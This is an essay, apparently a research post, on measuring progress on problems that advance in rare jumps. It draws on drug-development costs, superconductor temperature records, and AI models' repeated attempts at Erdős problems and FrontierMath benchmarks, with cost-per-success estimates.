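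DiMasi and colleagues' better-known figure of $2.6 billion also includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 10.5% a year. Including that return is reasonable when deciding whether to invest, but it makes the figure hard to compare with a simple cost per success, such as the one for OpenAI's proofs.

Later estimates of the average cost of developing a drug vary a lot. Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten (2020) used public accounts for 63 drugs, many from smaller companies, and originally put it at about $1.3 billion, including the cost of capital. Deloitte's 2025 review of 20 large companies put it at $2.2 billion. These differences come mostly from which companies are in the sample and how analysts treat failures and capital, so counting more approvals wouldn't remove them.

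Drug approvals can also hold steady while the research cost of each new drug rises steeply, so a count of approvals alone would miss the rise. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, after adjusting for inflation.

Five years is also too short to match spending with the approvals it leads to, because a drug typically takes about eight years to get from its first human trial to approval. If spending grows by 7% a year and approvals come ten years after the spending that led to them, dividing this year's spending by this year's approvals makes a drug look about twice as expensive as it is.

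### Jumps in physical technologies

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from the length of bridges to the energy of particle accelerators. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of the trends. It found a jump of more than a century in 15, or in 12 without the cases where the earlier trend was too unclear to extrapolate with confidence. Because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, the proportions are best read as upper limits for technology in general.

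Even in these trends, large, clear jumps accounted for an average of only 14% of total progress. In the trends that had at least one such jump, the average was 38%. Some of the remaining progress may also have come in jumps that were smaller or harder to verify.

If a record improves by only 0.1% a year, a single improvement of 10% is worth nearly a hundred years of progress, so a jump of a century can be a small step. The choice of measure matters as much here as it does for algorithms. Nuclear weapons delivered roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but no clear progress in energy per dollar. Penicillin was one of the great medical discoveries, yet AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the decline of US syphilis deaths.

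#### Superconductors

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for the highest such temperature is an example of a jump that changed the pace of later progress. The record was about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 and still below 30 K in early 1986. According to AI Impacts, theory at the time apparently suggested that 30 K was the limit.

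Two physicists at IBM, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, found superconductivity at around 35 K in a ceramic, a material few people had thought promising. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this as a jump of 26 years, meaning 26 years of progress at the previous rate. In 1987 other researchers replaced one of the elements in the ceramic and reached about 93 K, a jump of 140 years. At the earlier pace of 0.41 K a year, 140 years is about 57 K, nearly half of the total rise between 1911 and 1993.

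Measured in years of progress, the 1987 result was more than five times as large as the one before it. But the first ceramic superconductor was the more important discovery because it showed other researchers where to look, and it won Bednorz and Müller the Nobel Prize. Zhang's proof was likewise the most important step on its problem, though not the one that changed the score most.

A funder's view of the field would have depended almost entirely on when the five years began.

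| Years watched | Record before and after, at normal pressure | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1985 | 23 K, no change | 0 |
| 1986–1990 | 23 K to about 125 K | 20 K a year |
| 1994–1998 | About 134 K, no change | 0 |

In 1985, a funder could reasonably have stopped supporting the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, since the record hadn't moved for 12 years and theory seemed to explain why. Five years later, the same funder would have measured a pace 50 times the historical average. Even the lower rate that AI Impacts gives for the years after the 1987 jump, 5.7 K a year, would have been too high as a forecast. Projected forward from 1993, it would have put superconductors at room temperature by about 2021, when the record at normal pressure was still about 134 K.

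## How can progress be measured on a lumpy problem?

The most direct way to measure progress on a lumpy problem is to attempt it many times and count how often the attempts succeed. AI agents can do this, sometimes at great expense, but people can rarely make the same discovery twice. Researchers can also compare many unfinished runs, give credit for partial results, or count solutions to a list of problems chosen in advance. These methods replace one large step with many smaller observations, but they often measure something slightly different from progress on the original problem.

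### Repeating the attempt

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this "unit distance conjecture" by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. If progress is scored only as "solved" or "unsolved", the problem shows none for nearly 80 years and then a single step.

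OpenAI then ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute (the computing a model uses while working on an answer) and measured how often they succeeded. Each attempt still scores 0 or 1, but the success rate, which is the average score over many attempts, can take any value from 0 to 1. Plotting the success rate against test-time compute gives an expected returns curve that can rise gradually, even though the observed curve has only one step. In the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, one of the researchers said that a model with a lot of time gets "almost 50% correct".

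The first solution was therefore probably not a fluke. The researchers also said they were testing two different models at the time and had seen correct solutions from both.

#### Cost per success

The *cost per success* is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $100 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $500 on average. METR's review of capability metrics attributes this measure to Erol and colleagues (2025), who call it "cost-of-pass".

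The best length for an attempt depends on how quickly the success rate rises with spending. Here is an invented example.

| Cost of one run | Chance of success | Cost per success | Chance of at least one success for $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% | $1,000 | 34% (eight runs) |
| $100 | 20% | $500 | 59% (four runs) |
| $200 | 45% | $444 | 70% (two runs) |
| $400 | 60% | $667 | 60% (one run) |

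A longer run is better than several short ones until it costs $200, after which it is better to start again. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) compared OpenAI's curve with the curve expected from independent retries and found that longer reasoning raised the success rate faster. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have been in the range where longer runs are better.

A tester can't always fill in a table like this by checking a single $400 run at $50, $100 and $200. METR points out that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows how much it can spend, so the first $50 of a $400 run may differ from a $50 run.

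Rybin also roughly estimated the cost of the successful run. OpenAI published about 120 pages of summarised reasoning, and Rybin assumed that the full version was 20 times as long, or at most 2 million tokens. That would cost $100 at the highest raw price Rybin knew of, or $540 at the public price of GPT-5.5 Pro. If half of such runs succeed, the cost per success is between $200 and about $1,100. The true figure could be much higher if the 50% success rate required longer runs. The estimates also exclude the time mathematicians spent checking the proof.

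#### How many attempts?

Repeating the attempt is cheap only if the agent succeeds fairly often. Measuring a chance of success *p* with a relative error *e* takes about (1 − *p*)/(*pe*²) attempts. For an error of 20%, that is 25 attempts when *p* is 50% and about 2,500 when *p* is 1%. At $100 per attempt, the two measurements cost $2,500 and about $250,000.

A model's success rate on one problem also doesn't reliably predict its success rate on another. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes repeated attempts by a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems from Erdős's collection. The model had to write its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and it solved five at least once.

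| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | |

Overall, 14 of 192 attempts (7%) succeeded. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success, the chance of solving a particular problem on all six attempts would be about one in 7 million. So the model could solve a few of these problems reliably and most of them rarely or never.

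Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems on its first attempt, and thinks this is mostly because it can solve only a small share of them at all. If so, 250 attempts at one problem would most likely all fail, and trying 250 different problems once each would be better. If the model had a 0.4% chance on every problem, each approach would produce one successful attempt on average.

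A few failures don't show that a problem is out of reach. After three failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still 63%.

#### Why people can't repeat a discovery

Repeated attempts are informative only if the solver doesn't already know the answer. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma later got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. By then the result was public, and just knowing that the conjecture was false could have helped a lot. Timothy Gowers, a co-author of Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, for example, had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove it.

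A mathematician who has read the proof can't discover it again, and most of the experts who might have found it have now heard about it. Thomas Bloom argues in the *Remarks* that several unlikely things had to come together. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe in generalising Erdős's construction to other number systems, and know the right parts of number theory. Nobody knows how often that would happen per million dollars of mathematicians' time.

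The success rate gives a curve for the agent but not for humans. Erol and colleagues' method compares models and human experts on each problem and picks whichever has the lowest cost per success. This works for exam questions, which many people can attempt, but not for an open conjecture.

### Reading many runs together

On some lumpy problems the score does change during a run, but only a few times. A tester might save money by watching only the start of a run and predicting the rest. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can make such predictions.

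A skill score compares a forecast's error with the error from assuming the current value will never change. A skill of 1 is a perfect forecast, 0 is no better than assuming no change, and a negative skill is worse. On the smooth loss curves of ordinary training runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66, so its errors were about a third as large as those from assuming no change.

The same model failed on the progress curves of research agents, which show the best score so far. When it was given the first 5–20% of a single run, its skill was −0.11, compared with −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.08 for a statistical curve-fitting program. All three 95% confidence intervals included zero, so none of the three forecasters was clearly better or worse than assuming no change. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a description of the task and the run's settings increased its error by 27%.

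Zhao and colleagues explain that these curves are staircases with long flat stretches, and that the models kept predicting gains that never came. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one such case, in which an agent ran roughly 100 experiments on the design of an image classifier over about ten weeks. A single early change produced about 80% of the total gain in accuracy on one benchmark, and later the agent tried dozens of ideas with little improvement. Progress resumed when the researchers gave it access to published papers and let it change the code more freely. Nobody could have predicted that recovery from the curve alone, because it coincided with the researchers' decision to change the conditions.

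#### What several runs reveal

Zhao and colleagues got better results by pooling all the runs on a task. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the median final score from the first 20% of each run with a skill of 0.33, across 100 tasks with at least three runs each. A simple statistical baseline did equally well, so the improvement probably came from having more runs, not from the language model's understanding of the research.

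The model was also fairly good at ranking tasks by how much progress was still to come. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.42 with two runs per task and 0.63 with eight. The best baseline reached 0.54 using all the runs.

This method can be quite cheap. Doing the first fifth of eight runs costs as much as 1.6 complete runs and gives a laboratory a reasonable idea of which problems deserve more money. But ranking the problems doesn't show how much a further gain would cost.

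The median is also the wrong target for many lumpy problems. With a budget of $25,000, Project B (70 points per find, at an average of $175,000 each) has an 87% chance of finding nothing. The median result is zero, and a forecaster could predict that without learning anything about the other 13% of runs, which produce all the progress. When the only scores are "solved" and "unsolved", the early part of a run usually contains no information, because every run scores zero until the problem is solved.

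### Giving credit for partial progress

A finer score can greatly reduce the cost of measurement. Suppose each of Project B's finds takes exactly ten stages, and people can tell when each stage is complete. A stage then costs $17,500 on average. Observing 25 stages costs about $440,000, compared with $4.4 million for 25 finds.

But we can calculate the effort needed for a find from the effort needed for a stage only if we know how many stages a find takes. Suppose instead that each partial result has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a find. We would have to estimate that chance from completed finds, and after three of them our estimate would still have an error of about 55%. The finer score would measure how quickly partial results arrive, but we would still be unsure how many finds to expect from them.

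#### Progress towards a false conjecture

The unit distance problem shows that a sensible measure of partial progress can mislead badly. Erdős proved that the number of unit-distance pairs among *n* points in the plane can't grow faster than *n*^(3/2), and conjectured that the true exponent was essentially 1. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the proven limit to *n*^(4/3). Measured by the exponent, they had closed a third of the gap between Erdős's limit and his conjecture.

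The conjecture was false, though, so nobody could have covered the rest. The 1984 theorem still gives the best upper limit, but the disproof came from looking for better arrangements of points, and the record for those had barely changed since 1946. A funder who judged progress by the upper limit would have supported the wrong line of work. Judging by the best arrangement instead would have shown almost no progress for 80 years.

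The disproof also looks like almost no progress when measured by the exponent. A simplified version of the proof in the *Remarks* gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, while a refinement by Will Sawin gives 1.014. Almost all of the numerical gain came from the refinement, although the main discovery was that the exponent could exceed 1 at all.

#### Easier versions and hints

Another option is to test agents on easier versions of a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems, called FrontierMath: Open Problems, some of which came with "warm-up" versions that mathematicians had already solved. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups but showed little promise on the unsolved problems. Sometimes they recognised that a problem was open and gave up.

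AI later helped solve several problems on the benchmark, so success on the warm-ups may have been an early sign of that progress. But the warm-up results didn't indicate how long it would take or how much it would cost. The warm-ups tested whether a model understood the subject, while the open problems also required new ideas.

Gowers suggests a way to measure how difficult a proof is, which could also score partial progress. It is based on the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take *k* bits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. The first term is included because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible sets, so each extra bit doubles the search.

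Gowers's hints for the unit distance problem begin with "Look for a counterexample" and then suggest generalising the best known construction. A tester could give an agent these hints one at a time and record how many it needed. An agent that needed one hint would be closer to solving the problem alone than one that needed five, even though both would fail without help.

Nobody can write the hints until somebody has found a proof. The hints fit only that proof, so they might give little help to an agent that was close to a different one. Gowers also notes that some hints are short but very surprising, so the number of bits may understate how much they help. For open problems, this leaves the difficulty Terence Tao described, that nobody has a good way to judge AI's partial progress.

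### Counting solutions on a fixed list

Researchers can count solutions across a list of problems instead of dividing one problem into smaller parts. The list has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise successes are much more visible than failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Tao's remark about AI in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not", and describes the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

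Their own benchmark has both. Before testing any models on it, Bloom chose the 68 problems that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open. Five AI models then had one attempt each at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but its attempts at the whole list cost about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per solution. If Epoch AI had published only the successful attempts, solving a respected open problem would seem to cost about $230. The repeated attempts make the difference even larger. The cheapest solutions to the five solved problems cost less than $1,600 in total, while Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or $44,000 for each problem solved.

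The result still depends on the budget. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so Astra could not have found them within the benchmark's limit.

#### What the score leaves out

A score that a computer can check may miss some real successes. OpenAI's proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the proof used. A model could prove a result on this benchmark and still fail because it ran out of money while translating the proof into Lean.

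FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids this by choosing problems whose answers a program can check directly, such as a polynomial with a particular property. But some of these problems may have no such answer. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10–40% of them are unsolvable in the required form. If 30% of a list of 50 are unsolvable, an agent that solves ten has solved 20% of the list but 29% of the solvable problems.

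The list has also changed since its launch, growing from 14 problems to 50 by the end of July 2026. According to its change log, Epoch AI has removed several problems, some because the checking programs were unreliable. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the benchmark's first AI solution, but Epoch AI later removed that problem because it no longer considered it notable enough. In June Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, and in September it added a "human + AI" category for problems that it would previously have counted as solved by humans.

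These changes are reasonable, but they make a success rate harder to calculate. Removing a problem after an AI has solved it takes away a success, and hiding failed attempts makes the number of attempts look too small. Anyone who wants to measure the pace of progress should keep the original list, with every attempt, and report later corrections separately.

The list also does not provide a curve of human effort. Epoch AI asked the contributing mathematicians how long the best person for each problem would have to work on it to have a 50% chance of solving it. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, but they generally stressed that these guesses might be "no better than noise".

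#### Solutions that arrive together

Even 68 problems is a small sample when success is rare. A score of two out of 68 is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%, and a score of zero is consistent with a rate of up to 4%. So a single attempt at each problem isn't enough to show that Astra is better than the other four models. The repeated attempts make that more likely, since Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time. But a model with a 50% chance of solving each of those two problems would fail both a quarter of the time if it tried each once.

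The calculation also assumes that success on one problem is independent of success on the others. Seven of the 68 problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say that one new insight could conceivably solve all seven, although this would surprise them. If a model solved either all seven or none, the variance of the number solved would be proportional to 61 + 7², or 110, instead of 68. The list would then be only as informative as 42 independent problems.

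Different models also tend to succeed on the same problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs, divided into groups, on an older benchmark of 290 problems with known answers. Together the runs solved 165 of the problems, and 140 of those were solved in two or more groups. Testing five similar models therefore gives much less information than testing five unrelated ones.

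The way AI companies search for solutions adds to the bunching. In the *Remarks*, Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems, while a human mathematician usually chooses a few and tries to understand them deeply. When a new model can solve a certain kind of problem, many solutions may appear on the same day.

Such a batch, like djbinder's count of famous problems, is weak evidence of how often advances occur. A better way to measure the pace is to give every new model the same problems under the same budget and compare scores across releases. Epoch AI plans to keep testing new models on FrontierMath Erdős, but it will have to leave out problems whose published solutions newer models could have seen in training, so the usable list will shrink over time.

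### Reporting bounds instead of a curve

If none of these methods is possible, researchers can still report their total spending, including on failures, and the range of costs consistent with the result. In the benchmark run, Claude Fable 5 spent $300 on each of 68 problems and solved none. By the 3/*x* rule for projects without a success, its average cost per solution on this list is probably above $6,800. Astra's two solutions give a 95% range of about $2,800 to $84,000. These figures apply only to Lean proofs with a limit of $300 per problem, so a report should include those conditions.

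Sometimes a bound is enough to settle a comparison. Suppose mathematicians spent 10,000 hours on the unit distance problem before 2026. This number is invented, but Noga Alon writes in the *Remarks* that probably every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, those hours would have cost $1.5 million. Since they produced no solution, the average human cost of a solution would probably be above $500,000.

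Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove the conjecture. If only a tenth of it went into looking for a counterexample, the lower limit on the cost of finding one falls to $50,000. That is still more than 40 times the rough upper figure of $1,100 for the AI model. Even if the first figure is five times too high and the second five times too low, the model was cheaper on this problem, not counting the cost of training it and checking its proof.

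This comparison is possible only because the AI model succeeded. For the 63 Erdős problems that Astra failed to solve, and that people hadn't solved either when Epoch AI chose them, we have only a lower limit on what a solution would cost humans or AI models. Spending more without finding a solution would raise those limits, but it wouldn't show which of the two could solve the problems more cheaply.
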